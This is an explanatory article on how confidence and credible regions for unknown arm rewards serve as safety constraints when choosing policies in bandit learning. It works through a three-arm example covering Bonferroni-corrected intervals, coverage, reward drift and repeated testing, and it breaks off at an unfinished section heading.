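# Confidence and credible regions for unknown rewards, and their use as safety constraints in bandit learning

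## The problem: choosing a safe policy when rewards are unknown

Bandit learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with repeated choice among options whose rewards are unknown. A website or hospital may trust its current policy, or rule for choosing, and want to try a new one, but tolerate only a small loss of performance. The size of that loss depends on the unknown rewards. One solution is to compute from past records a set of possible values that very probably contains the true rewards. The set then serves as a safety constraint, because a new policy is adopted only if the loss would be tolerable for every possibility in the set. The set can be a confidence region, computed by a method that would capture the true rewards in a high proportion of repeated datasets, or a credible region, which contains them with high probability given a prior and the observed data.

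### Arms, policies and logged data

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic bandit model, in which an algorithm picks one of K options, called arms, in each round and collects a reward. Each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution that is unknown to the algorithm, which observes only the reward of the arm it picked. For example, a news site might show each visitor one headline, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, or a medical trial might give each patient one of several drugs. The algorithm can't learn whether an arm is better than the others without trying it, so it must sometimes pick arms that may turn out badly.

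Write r_a for the mean reward of arm a and r = (r_1, …, r_K) for the vector of all the means. Each mean lies between 0 and 1, so r is a point in the cube [0,1]^K. A policy π is a probability distribution over the arms: π(a) is the probability of picking arm a, and the K probabilities sum to 1. The value of a policy is the reward it earns on average per round,

π·r = π(1)r_1 + π(2)r_2 + … + π(K)r_K.

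The value is a mean, so even when a guarantee on it holds, rewards can still be low by chance over some stretch of rounds.

The trusted policy, or baseline policy, is π0. It is usually the policy already in use, which Zhu and Kveton (2021) call the production policy in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*. They allow it to randomise because capacity limits or fairness requirements may prevent a company from always choosing the same arm. The logged data, D0, contain past choices and the rewards that followed. Off-policy learning means using such data to choose a new policy without first running that policy.

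A small example makes the quantities concrete. There are three arms, and the baseline policy is π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The log holds 1,000 rounds in the same proportions:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability π0(a) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rounds in the log | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Sample mean of the reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The log is non-adaptive, meaning that its counts were fixed in advance and no reward influenced a later choice. The noise in a single reward is sub-Gaussian with scale σ = 0.5, so its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. Any reward between 0 and 1, such as a click, satisfies this. If the true means equal the sample means, the baseline earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.52 per round. Arm 2 has a higher sample mean, 0.6, but the baseline picks it in only three rounds out of ten. The obvious improvement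 is to pick it more often, but it is hard to know how much more often is safe.

### The safety constraint

A policy π is safe if it earns at least a share 1−ε of what the baseline earns:

π·r ≥ (1−ε) π0·r.

The number ε is the largest fraction of the baseline's value that a new policy may lose. In the example, ε = 0.1, so a new policy must achieve at least 90% of that value.

This kind of constraint comes from work on conservative bandits. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to experiment with its landing page but must not lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They require that after every round t the learner's total mean reward be at least (1−ε)t times the mean reward of a default arm. (They write α for ε, while Zhu and Kveton write α for 1−ε.) Because the requirement applies to a running total, each round on the default arm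 adds ε times its mean reward to a budget, and the learner can use that budget to try arms it knows less well. Earlier algorithms could also bound the loss against a default arm, but only at a fixed final time, and they could explore too much at the start.

Later papers, such as *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), also use a stricter, stage-wise form, in which the constraint must hold in each round separately. The constraint on a single policy resembles this form because a surplus from earlier rounds cannot offset a shortfall in the current one. However, it is looser in that it bounds an average over arms, so a policy may give some probability to a poor arm as long as better arms make up for it.

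The baseline's own value is another point of difference. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* takes the baseline's reward as known, and so does the main setting of *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016). That is reasonable for a policy with a long history. In the constraint above, though, the unknown r stands on both sides. Moving everything to one side gives

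r·(π − (1−ε)π0) ≥ 0.

Let w be the vector π − (1−ε)π0. Its entry for arm a is the probability of choosing a under π minus 90% (in the example) of its probability under the baseline, and the entries always sum to ε. For a fixed reward vector r, the constraint is linear in π, so it divides the set of policies along a flat boundary. The left side of the constraint is also linear in r when π is fixed, so finding the worst rewards for a policy means minimising a linear function. The method is computable almost entirely because of these two properties.

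It matters that r appears once, in a single expression. Comparing a separate lower bound for the value of π with an upper bound for the value of π0 can count the same uncertainty twice. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) illustrates this by comparing an action with itself. Suppose the baseline's value lies between 0.45 and 0.59, the candidate policy is the baseline, and a candidate must achieve at least 0.9 times the baseline's value. Separate bounds give 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.59 = −0.081, so the baseline fails the test against itself. In the single expression, both values are the same unknown number, so the difference is a tenth of that number and its lower bound is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. Double counting therefore lowers the bound by 0.126. It also lowers the bound for policies that are similar but not identical, because their estimation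 errors largely coincide.

A relative constraint also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If every arm's reward rises by a constant b, the left side of the constraint rises by bε, so a large enough b makes any policy pass. If the baseline's value is negative, the baseline itself violates the constraint, because 90% of a negative number is greater than the number. The constraint therefore suits quantities with a natural zero, such as clicks or sales. With rewards in [0,1], the baseline always passes. For models in which rewards can be negative, Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, assume that the baseline's value is nonnegative. Zhu and Kveton mention an additive version, in which a policy's value may fall below the baseline's by at most a fixed amount. This version does not depend on where zero lies.

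### What safety requires without data

Suppose that there is no log, and that r may be any point of the cube [0,1]^K. A policy is then safe only if it satisfies the constraint for all of these points. Zhu and Kveton, and after them Wan and colleagues, show that this is equivalent to a simple rule for each arm:

π(a) ≥ (1−ε)π0(a) for every arm a.

To prove this, suppose first that the rule holds. Then every entry of w is zero or positive. Rewards are never negative, so r·w is also zero or positive, and the constraint holds for every r. Now suppose the rule fails for some arm a. Take the reward vector with r_a = 1 and a reward of 0 for every other arm. The new policy earns π(a), which is less than (1−ε) times the baseline's reward of π0(a). The constraint fails at this point of the cube, so the policy is not safe.

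In the example, the rule sets minimum probabilities of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09 for the three arms. These add up to 0.9, leaving 0.1 to allocate freely. The policy π = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) swaps the baseline's probabilities for the first two arms. At the sample means, its expected reward is 0.55, compared with 0.52 for the baseline. Without data, however, π is inadmissible because it gives arm 1 a probability below 0.54. If the reward vector were r = (1, 0, 0), the expected reward of π would be 0.3, below the required 0.54.

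The free share equals ε for any number of arms and any baseline, so every policy that obeys the rule is a mixture (1−ε)π0 + εb. Here b = w/ε, which is a distribution over the arms because its entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. According to Wan and colleagues, mixing a small amount of another policy into the baseline is the most popular way to explore safely. If nothing is known about the rewards, these mixtures are the only safe policies, and the only remaining choice is b.

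The usual answers to that question are often poor. Zhu and Kveton give an example in which the baseline policy is π0 = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and the goal is to collect data on all three arms while keeping at least 80% of the baseline's value. Mixing in as much uniform exploration as this rule permits gives (0.205, 0.315, 0.48). The policy (0.26, 0.26, 0.48) meets the same minimum probabilities but raises the smallest probability from 0.205 to 0.26, which improves the estimates for the arm with the least data.

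However, the size of the free share limits the gain for any choice of b. If the operator in the running example puts the whole free tenth on arm 2, the policy becomes (0.54, 0.37, 0.09) and earns 0.528 at the sample means, while always picking arm 2 would earn 0.6. Under the rule, the operator can collect only a tenth of the apparent gain.

The rule is even more restrictive when the policy depends on a context, such as which user has just arrived. The rewards might be zero in all contexts but one, so the rule must hold in each context separately, and gains for some users cannot offset losses for others.

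### Replacing the cube by a region

The vector (1, 0, 0) is a fair objection when nobody has tried the arms. After 1,000 logged rounds it is hard to take seriously. It puts the mean of arm 1 at 1 and that of arm 2 at 0, when 600 rounds of the first averaged 0.5 and 300 rounds of the second averaged 0.6. With σ = 0.5 both discrepancies exceed twenty standard errors. The remedy is to drop such vectors from consideration. From the log D0 the learner computes a region C, a subset of the cube that contains the true rewards except with some small failure probability δ, and it asks for safety only there:

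r·(π − (1−ε)π0) ≥ 0 for every r in C.

In the example, δ = 0.05. If the true reward vector lies in C, every policy that passes this test is safe, because the test covers that vector.

That argument holds for all policies at once, so the learner can look at the log, build C, and then search through as many policies as it likes. This is a practical advantage of bounding the rewards rather than the value of one policy. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) instead compute a lower bound on the value of a particular policy directly from logged data. They compare it with a threshold, which in their first experiment is 95% of the logging policy's average reward. Their bound is valid only if the policy is independent of the data used to compute it, so they have to split the log in two, train on one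 half and check safety on the other.

A smaller region allows more policies. Zhu and Kveton consider a region made up of one interval per arm. A policy can then give an arm less probability than the no-data floor if it moves enough probability to arms whose rewards are reliably high. If every interval widens to [0,1], the no-data floor applies again.

The same happens with individual arms that have no logged data. If the baseline never picks a new arm, that arm's reward may be 0, so in the worst case a policy earns nothing from choosing it. Kiyohara and colleagues found this problem in their own method. They ran a simulation based on film ratings, in which the logging policy could recommend 800 films but not the 200 new ones. Their safe learner almost always stayed above the threshold, but it hardly ever recommended a new film.

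Zhu and Kveton developed the approach in *Safe Optimal Design with Applications in Off-Policy Learning* (conference version, 2022) to design logging policies, which collect data for later use. They wanted good estimates for all the arms. Wan and colleagues adapted the safety constraint to the narrower task of comparing one target policy with the baseline, where it helps to use few rounds on arms that the two policies pick equally often. Their appendix lists the usual ways to build C: an interval for each arm, corrected for the number of arms; a region from a Gaussian posterior; and an ellipsoid for models in which the arms share parameters. The literature on logging policies is still small, and Douglas, Persson and Provost observe in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) that much of it concerns safe ones. *SaVeR* extends the problem to reinforcement learning, where a choice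 also affects later situations.

For the policy (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), which the no-data rule excludes, the vector w is (−0.24, 0.33, 0.01). At the sample means, r·w = 0.082, which is well above zero. r·w falls if arm 1's reward is higher than its sample mean or if the other two arms' rewards are lower than theirs. The policy is safe for a region C exactly when r·w is at least zero for every reward vector r in C, so its safety depends on how far C extends in those directions.

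## What confidence and credible regions guarantee

If C is a confidence or credible region, the operator can conclude that a policy that passes the safety test is safe with probability at least 1−δ. But "probability" means something different for each type of region, and the difference can be large.

### What is random

A confidence region treats the true reward vector r as fixed and the dataset as random. Write C(D0) for the region that a method computes from the log D0. The method's coverage at r is the probability that C(D0) contains r when the log comes from arms with those mean rewards. C is a confidence region at level 1−δ if its coverage is high enough whatever the true rewards are:

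P(r ∈ C(D0) | r) ≥ 1−δ for every r in [0,1]^K.

Coverage is a property of the method, not of any one result, as Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) stress in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*. For any given log, the region either contains r or does not. The 95% is how often the method's region would contain r across all the logs that the same arms might have produced.

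A credible region treats the log as fixed and the rewards as random. It needs a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the operator knows or believes about the rewards before seeing the log. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the log to give the posterior distribution. C is a credible region at level 1−δ if the posterior gives it at least that much probability:

P(r ∈ C | D0) ≥ 1−δ.

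In the terms of *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a confidence interval is random in an aleatoric sense, because repeating the experiment would give different noisy data and so a different interval. A posterior treats the parameter itself as random in an epistemic sense, because the observer does not know its value.

For a policy that passes the safety test, the two definitions give these guarantees:

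- **Confidence region:** for any true rewards, at most a share δ of datasets lead to an unsafe policy.
- **Credible region:** given this dataset and this prior, the probability that the policy is unsafe is at most δ.

In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) prove a matching pair of theorems for reinforcement learning, where the unknowns are the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

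### Where the two guarantees come apart

As an example, one arm has 25 observations with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, and the prior for its mean reward is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05. The sample mean x̄ has a standard error of 0.5/√25 = 0.1, twice the prior's standard deviation, so the prior gets four times as much weight as the data. The posterior mean is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × x̄ and the posterior standard deviation is 0.0447 (a later section derives the formulas). The 95% credible interval extends 1.96 × 0.0447 = 0.0877 on either side of the posterior mean.

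If the true mean is instead fixed at 0.5 and the dataset varies, the posterior mean varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The interval misses 0.5 only if the posterior mean is more than four standard deviations away, which almost never happens.

If the true mean is 0.6, the posterior mean varies around 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. The credible interval reaches 0.6 only if the posterior mean is at least 0.6 − 0.0877 = 0.5123. That threshold is 0.38 standard deviations below 0.52, so the interval covers the true mean only 65% of the time. The confidence interval x̄ ± 0.196 covers the true mean 95% of the time, whatever its value, but is more than twice as wide.

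| True mean | Prior standard deviations from 0.5 | Coverage of the credible interval | Coverage of the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.55 | 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 0.60 | 2 | 65% | 95% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 5% | 95% |

Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, plot the same pattern for an 80% interval, with coverage above 80% where the prior density is high and below 80% where it is low. They also prove that coverage averaged over the prior equals the nominal level. Suppose r is drawn from the prior and a log is then drawn from the arms. The probability that C contains r is the average coverage over the prior, and it is also the average over logs of the posterior probability of C. That posterior probability is 95% for every log, so the average coverage is 95% too.

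An operator with hundreds of arms might accept that average, provided that the prior matches how the arms' means actually vary. Heinrich and colleagues mention a similar argument for accepting average coverage over many experiments, but add that most frequentists in high-energy physics reject it. With three arms the average is less reassuring, because the misses are concentrated on unusual arms. When the true mean is 0.6, virtually every interval that misses it lies too low. The policy (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) halves the baseline's probability of arm 1, and a region that understates arm 1's reward also understates the loss from doing so. The problem might not be visible in the data either, because under this prior the average of 25 observations has a standard deviation of 0.11, so an average of 0.6 would look ordinary.

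Confidence intervals have the converse weakness. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) points out that such an interval can be quite unlikely to contain the true value for particular observations. If the 25 observations average 0.75, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.554 to 0.946. If the prior above is correct, the posterior mean is 0.55 and the true mean has only a 46% probability of lying in that interval. An operator who trusts the prior should not describe this interval as 95% certain. According to Heinrich and colleagues, an interval method can have both constant coverage and constant posterior probability only in a few special cases.

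More data reduce the disagreement. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) cites Hartigan's 1966 result that, for a standard credible interval, the gap between coverage and the nominal level shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of observations. But the constant can be large. In the example, coverage at a true mean of 0.6 rises from 65% with 25 observations to 78% with 100. It is only 90% with 600, the number of observations of arm 1 in the running example's log.

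Published experiments may not reveal this problem. Wan and colleagues simulated separate arms, built credible regions from Gaussian priors, and found negligible losses from safety violations. But they centred each arm's prior on its true mean, and with about ten logged rounds per arm and a noise standard deviation of 3, the prior outweighed the data by roughly twenty to one. Their results show that the method works when the prior is well placed, but they didn't test it with a misplaced prior.

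### From the region to a safe policy

The safety argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The true reward vector r lies in C with probability at least 1−δ.
2. The chosen policy satisfies the safety constraint for every reward vector in C.
3. Therefore the chosen policy satisfies the constraint at the true r with probability at least 1−δ.

Only premise 1 is uncertain. Premise 2 is a matter of computation, and the operator can always meet it by choosing the baseline, which satisfies the constraint for any nonnegative rewards. If r is in C, the policy is safe, so it can be unsafe only when r is outside C, which happens with probability at most δ. The policy may still be safe when r is outside C, because r may lie outside in a direction that does not matter for that policy. The true failure rate can therefore be well below δ.

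Premise 1 depends on the statistical model behind the region. For a confidence region, the assumed noise scale must be correct, and the method must suit how the data were collected, since adaptively collected data need a different construction from data collected non-adaptively. A credible region also depends on the prior.

A region can satisfy premise 1 and still be useless for a particular log. Heinrich and colleagues note that some frequentist methods with correct coverage occasionally produce empty intervals. Every policy passes a test over an empty region because there are no reward vectors to check. The failure probability δ already allows for such cases, but an empty region cannot contain r, so an operator who sees one should keep the baseline.

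### Choosing the policy after seeing the data

The argument holds however the operator finds the policy. Suppose instead that the operator computes a separate 95% lower bound for each of 20 policies and adopts the policy with the highest bound. If the errors were independent, at least one bound would be wrong with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Choosing the highest bound also favours policies whose bounds are too high. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, avoid this problem by splitting the data, as Kiyohara and colleagues do.

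A region for the rewards does not require splitting the data, because the test is correct for every policy whenever r lies in C. *Valid post-selection inference* (2013) applies the same idea to regression, where analysts often choose variables after looking at the data. Its intervals hold simultaneously for all the models an analyst might choose, so they remain valid even when the choice is informal or post hoc.

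Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018) prove in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* that simultaneous validity is also necessary if the method of choice is unrestricted. In their proof, an adversary selects a model whose region misses its target whenever one exists, so the selected model's region is correct only when every model's region is. The proof does not depend on regression, so it also applies to bounds on policies. This protection can be excessive when the operator is not an adversary. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) reduces the correction by protecting only the choices that were plausible given the data, such as the few treatments that came close to looking best.

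The operator may change ε or the baseline after looking at the log, because C describes only the rewards. But the operator has to fix δ and the method for computing C beforehand, because trying several methods and keeping the region that lets a favourite policy pass means that the failure probability is no longer δ.

The share δ in a confidence region's guarantee refers to all datasets, including those in which the operator keeps the baseline. Suppose the procedure recommends a new policy in only 10% of all datasets, and an unsafe one in 5% of all datasets. The guarantee holds with δ = 0.05, yet half of the new policies are unsafe. Kuchibhotla and colleagues point out that, in general, a guarantee over all datasets does not imply one for the datasets that led to a particular choice. Some methods do give guarantees for those datasets, but only for selection rules specified in advance. A credible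 region avoids the problem if the prior is right, because its guarantee holds given each dataset separately, and so for any group of datasets that led to the same choice.

### Rewards that change after logging

The region describes the rewards at the time of logging, which may differ from those the policy earns once deployed. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) gives examples of change that is slow, such as a robot wearing out, and sudden, such as media coverage altering public opinion of a product. If the true reward vector moves from r to r′, premise 1 still holds for r, but the conclusion requires it to hold for r′.

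Chandak and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated recommender system whose rewards followed a seasonal cycle. A new policy counted as unsafe if it performed worse than the existing one, and the target was a failure rate of at most 5%. A safety test that assumed constant rewards never failed when the rewards were constant. When the rewards changed, it failed 19.8%, 15.3% and 11.9% of the time at three increasing speeds. The slowest change caused the most failures because faster change made the performance estimates noisier. The noise widened the confidence intervals, so the test approved fewer new policies.

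The paper's own method fits a trend to each policy's past performance and forecasts from it. Its failure rates were 4.7%, 6.4% and 6.6%, close to the target but sometimes above it. The method also requires performance to change smoothly and independently of the learner's actions. If rewards could change without limit, past data would not constrain future rewards, so the region would again have to be the whole cube and the no-data rule would apply.

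If the operator knows that no arm's mean moves by more than η, a simpler solution is to extend C by η in every coordinate. For the policy (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), with w = (−0.24, 0.33, 0.01), this lowers the worst-case value of r·w by at most (0.24 + 0.33 + 0.01)η = 0.58η. At the sample means r·w is 0.082, so a possible change of about 0.14 per arm would use up the entire margin, even with no estimation error. The value of η has to come from knowledge of the application because it cannot be guaranteed from the log.

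When rewards change seasonally, future performance can be estimated from past rounds that share a feature with the target date, such as the day of the week. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) does this, and uses a regression model to reduce the error from changes that the feature does not capture. An operator planning a weekend policy could compute C from weekend rounds alone. If these are two-sevenths of the log, the intervals become almost twice as wide, and the region still does not account for changes that are not weekly.

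### Using the procedure repeatedly

If an operator collects a new log and computes a new region m times, the probability that at least one region misses the true rewards can be as high as mδ. With δ = 0.05 and m = 20, this bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. Even if the failures are independent, the probability of at least one can still be 64%. The expected share of regions that miss is at most 5%, which may be enough for an operator who can tolerate an occasional bad policy.

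To limit the chance of any failure in the series to δ, the operator can give each of the m regions a failure probability of δ/m. With Gaussian intervals and m = 20, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors, which makes the intervals about 50% wider. If the number of repetitions is unknown, the j-th region can have failure probability δ/(j(j+1)), since these terms sum to δ over an infinite series. Chandak and colleagues are less strict in their own repeated tests. They reuse old test data, which makes successive tests dependent, and report that the resulting error can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming constant rewards.

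The baseline can also get worse if each accepted policy becomes the next baseline. With a loss of up to 10% allowed each time, the value after five replacements may be only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the original, even if every region contains the true rewards. Measuring every new policy against the original π0 prevents these losses from compounding.

### Expected, realised and recorded rewards

A safe policy's average reward over a number of rounds can still fall below the required level, because the constraint applies only to the mean reward π·r. Suppose that rewards are clicks and that the true means equal the sample means in the running example, so the required level is 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.468. The policy (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) has a value of 0.55, so it is safe, but its average reward over 100 rounds falls below 0.468 about 4% of the time. For the baseline, this happens about 14% of the time.

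Over many rounds, the operator can allow for this noise by adding a margin to the required level. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average over T rounds falls more than 0.5√(2 log(1/δ′)/T) below its mean with probability at most δ′. For T = 1,000 and δ′ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039. If a policy's value exceeds the required level by this margin, its realised average also meets that level with probability at least 1 − δ′. The total failure probability is then at most δ + δ′. No useful margin of this kind exists for a single patient, so protecting individuals requires a different constraint, such as a limit on the probability of a very bad outcome.

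The logged rewards may also differ from what the operator cares about. The operator of a news site records clicks but may want readers to find the articles worthwhile. Suppose half the clicks on headline 2 come from readers who feel misled and leave at once. The headline's recorded mean is 0.6, but its mean in worthwhile visits is 0.3. If the other two headlines have no such problem, the policy (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) earns 0.37 worthwhile visits per round, less than the 0.387 that the constraint requires. More data would not fix this, because the region would still narrow around the mean click rates.

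A distortion is harmless if it multiplies every arm's real reward by the same factor, because the factor cancels from both sides of the constraint. If the distortion differs between arms but the operator can bound it, the operator can extend the region as for drift. Without such a bound, the operator can't correct the distortion from the click log, which contains no information about how many clicks were worthwhile. The operator would need to measure the real outcome directly, for instance by surveying a sample of readers for each headline.

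## One interval per arm with a Bonferroni correction

The simplest region C is a box with one interval for each arm's mean reward. To build it, the operator works out how far one sample mean is likely to be from the true mean, then allows for such an error in any of the K sample means.

### The interval for one arm

Take an arm with true mean r and n independent rewards, whose sample mean is r̂. Zhu and Kveton define sub-Gaussian noise by a condition on its exponential moments. Noise X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if

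E[exp(sX)] ≤ exp(s²σ²/2) for every real number s.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. The error of the sample mean, r̂ − r, satisfies the same condition with σ²/n in place of σ², because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials.

The next step uses Markov's inequality: a nonnegative random variable reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Applying this to exp(s(r̂ − r)) gives, for any positive s,

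P(r̂ − r ≥ u) ≤ exp(s²σ²/(2n) − su).

The right side is smallest at s = nu/σ², where it equals exp(−nu²/(2σ²)). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so the sample mean is off by u or more with probability at most 2 exp(−nu²/(2σ²)). Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability δ′ and solving for u gives the half-width of the interval:

u = σ√(2 log(2/δ′)/n),

where log is the natural logarithm. For arm 1 of the running example, with n = 600, σ = 0.5 and δ′ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.055.

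### From K intervals to a box

Three such intervals do not form a 95% region, because the chances of a miss add up over arms just as they do over repeated regions. The rule behind both sums is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The remedy is also the same. Each of the K intervals gets a failure probability of δ/K, an adjustment called the Bonferroni correction. Substituting δ′ = δ/K gives the half-width for arm a, which has n_a logged rounds:

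σ√(2 log(2K/δ)/n_a).

Wan and colleagues use this box with a separate noise scale σ_a for each arm. In the running example, all three arms have σ = 0.5, and with δ = 0.05 the logarithm is log 120 = 4.79.

| | Rounds | Sample mean | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 600 | 0.5 | 0.063 | [0.437, 0.563] |
| Arm 2 | 300 | 0.6 | 0.089 | [0.511, 0.689] |
| Arm 3 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.155 | [0.245, 0.555] |

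The box is the set of all reward vectors whose three entries lie in these intervals. It contains the true vector with probability at least 95%.

The Bonferroni correction doesn't require the arms to be independent. Suppose the same patients try several drugs, and patients who respond well to one tend to respond well to the others. The errors of the sample means are then correlated. When two intervals miss at once, the sum of their miss probabilities counts that case twice, so the sum can only overstate the chance that at least one interval misses. Independence matters within each arm, though, because the tail bound multiplies the exponential moments of separate rewards. If a drug's 100 results came from only ten patients, its interval would be too narrow.

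The derivation also treats the counts n_a as fixed. If the baseline policy picks arms at random, the counts vary between logs but carry no information about the rewards, so the argument holds for whatever counts occur. If logging is adaptive, meaning the counts depend on earlier rewards, we need the tools introduced later for linear bandits.

### Dividing the failure probability unequally

The union bound works for any shares δ_1, …, δ_K that add up to δ, and Wan and colleagues note that the split need not be equal. An operator can give larger shares, and so narrower intervals, to the arms that matter most to the safety constraint. For the policy (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the vector w is (−0.24, 0.33, 0.01), so an error in arm 3's mean hardly affects r·w. Compared with equal shares, shares of 0.024, 0.024 and 0.002 narrow the intervals for arms 1 and 2 by about 4% and widen the interval for arm 3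 by 20%. The largest amount by which errors within the box can lower r·w shrinks by only 3%, because the interval widths depend on the shares through the square root of a logarithm.

Shifting error probability between the two ends of an interval can help more. Suppose the operator expects to move probability from arm 1 to the other two arms. This move could do harm if arm 1 is better than it looks or the others are worse. The operator can therefore put each arm's whole share of δ on the upper end for arm 1 and the lower end for the others. This replaces log(2K/δ) by log(K/δ) and brings those ends about 7.5% closer to the sample means. The region becomes r_1 ≤ 0.558, r_2 ≥ 0.517 and r_3 ≥ 0.257, with the other ends at 0 or 1. It is still valid for every policy, but a policy that cuts arm 2 below its no-data minimum of 0.27 must now allow for arm 2 having a mean of 1.

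The shares are part of the method for computing C, so the operator must fix them before looking at the rewards. If the log is non-adaptive, the operator may look at the counts before fixing the shares.

### Clipping and arms without data

When an arm has few observations, its interval may extend beyond the possible range of mean rewards. For example, ten rewards averaging 0.9 give a half-width of 0.489 and an interval from 0.411 to 1.389. The operator can clip this to [0.411, 1]. Clipping does not reduce coverage, because the true mean lies in [0,1] by assumption. This argument does not directly apply to a credible region with a Gaussian prior, which gives some probability to means outside [0,1]. In the running example, clipping has no effect because all three intervals already lie inside [0,1].

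The formula divides by n_a, so it fails for an arm with no data. Wan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming at least one observation per arm. Without that assumption, an untried arm keeps the interval [0,1]. This interval always contains the true value, so the arm needs no share of δ. Adding an untried fourth arm to the example would therefore leave the first three intervals unchanged.

A few observations may not narrow an arm's interval at all. In the running example, nine rewards averaging 0.5 give a half-width of 0.516, so the interval is still [0,1] after clipping. An arm with that average needs at least ten observations to have a narrower interval.

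### What the correction costs

Correcting for three arms widens each interval by 14%. Very little of this comes from the looseness of the union bound. If the arms' errors are independent, the operator can use the exact Šidák split, which chooses δ′ so that (1 − δ′)^K = 1 − δ. For three arms, this raises δ′ from 0.01667 to 0.01695 and narrows the intervals by about 0.2%, which is too little to justify assuming independence.

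The correction also grows slowly with the number of arms. Going from 3 arms to 1,000 raises the logarithm from 4.79 to 10.6 and widens the intervals by about 49%. Each arm needs 2.2 times as many observations to keep the same half-width. Getting those observations is the greater difficulty with 1,000 arms. If the 1,000 rounds in the example's log were spread evenly over 1,000 arms, each arm would have one observation and every interval would be close to [0,1].

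The same difficulty arises when rewards depend on a context. A contextual bandit has a separate mean for each combination of context and arm, so the box needs an interval for each combination. Suppose the log in the running example covers 20 equally common types of visitor, each with the same proportions of arms as the whole log. There are now 60 means, and each type has 30, 15 and 5 observations of arms 1, 2 and 3. The half-width for arm 1 rises from 0.063 to 0.36. Going from 3 to 60 intervals widens it by a factor of 1.28, and dividing the data by 20 widens it by a factor of 4.47. For arm 3 the half-width is 0.88, so the interval is [0,1] for any type whose five rewards average between 0.12 and 0.88. Useful regions for many contexts therefore usually require a model in which observations of one combination give information about others.

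Even with three arms, the tail bound is looser than the union bound. It has to hold for all sub-Gaussian noise, and it places each end of the interval 3.09 standard errors from the sample mean. For the same corrected level, 2.39 standard errors would be enough if the noise were known to be Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. With such noise, the box built from the tail bound covers the true rewards about 99.4% of the time.

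### When the noise scale is wrong

All of this assumes that σ is known. If an operator sets it too low, the intervals are too narrow by the same proportion, and the effect on coverage depends heavily on the number of arms. The table shows the coverage of a nominal 95% box when the noise is Gaussian with a true standard deviation of 0.5 and the arms are independent.

| Assumed σ | Coverage, 3 arms | Coverage, 1,000 arms |
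|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 68% | almost 0% |

The tail bound is loose enough that the intervals keep their stated joint coverage when σ is underestimated by 20% with three arms, but not with 1,000. If σ is set to half its true value, about 21 of the 1,000 intervals miss their means on average, so the box is extremely unlikely to contain all the means. More data do not help, because the interval width and the typical error shrink at the same rate.

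Using the sample standard deviation as σ in the formula is also unsafe. If 1% of visitors click on a headline, there is a 37% chance of no clicks in 100 rounds. The sample standard deviation is then zero and the interval is the single point 0, which misses the true mean. Even the true standard deviation can be too small to use as σ. At a 1% click rate it is 0.10, but the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is 0.33.

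Hoeffding's inequality gives a value of σ that is always safe for bounded rewards. If rewards lie between a and b, this value is (b − a)/2. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is 1/2, as in the running example, and the half-width is √(log(2/δ′)/(2n)). *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) also clips the interval to [0,1]. Every individual reward must lie within the assumed bounds, because bounding only the mean does not bound the noise.

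The drawback of this safety, as *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is that the bound is calibrated to the worst distribution on the range. That distribution puts half the rewards at each end. Clicks at rates of 0.4 to 0.6 come close to it, so σ = 0.5 suits the running example. Worst-case calibration suits a shop much less well if a visit can bring in anything from £0 to £500 but usually brings in less than £20. After 600 visits, the half-width for one of three arms would be about £32.

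### Intervals that adapt to the variance

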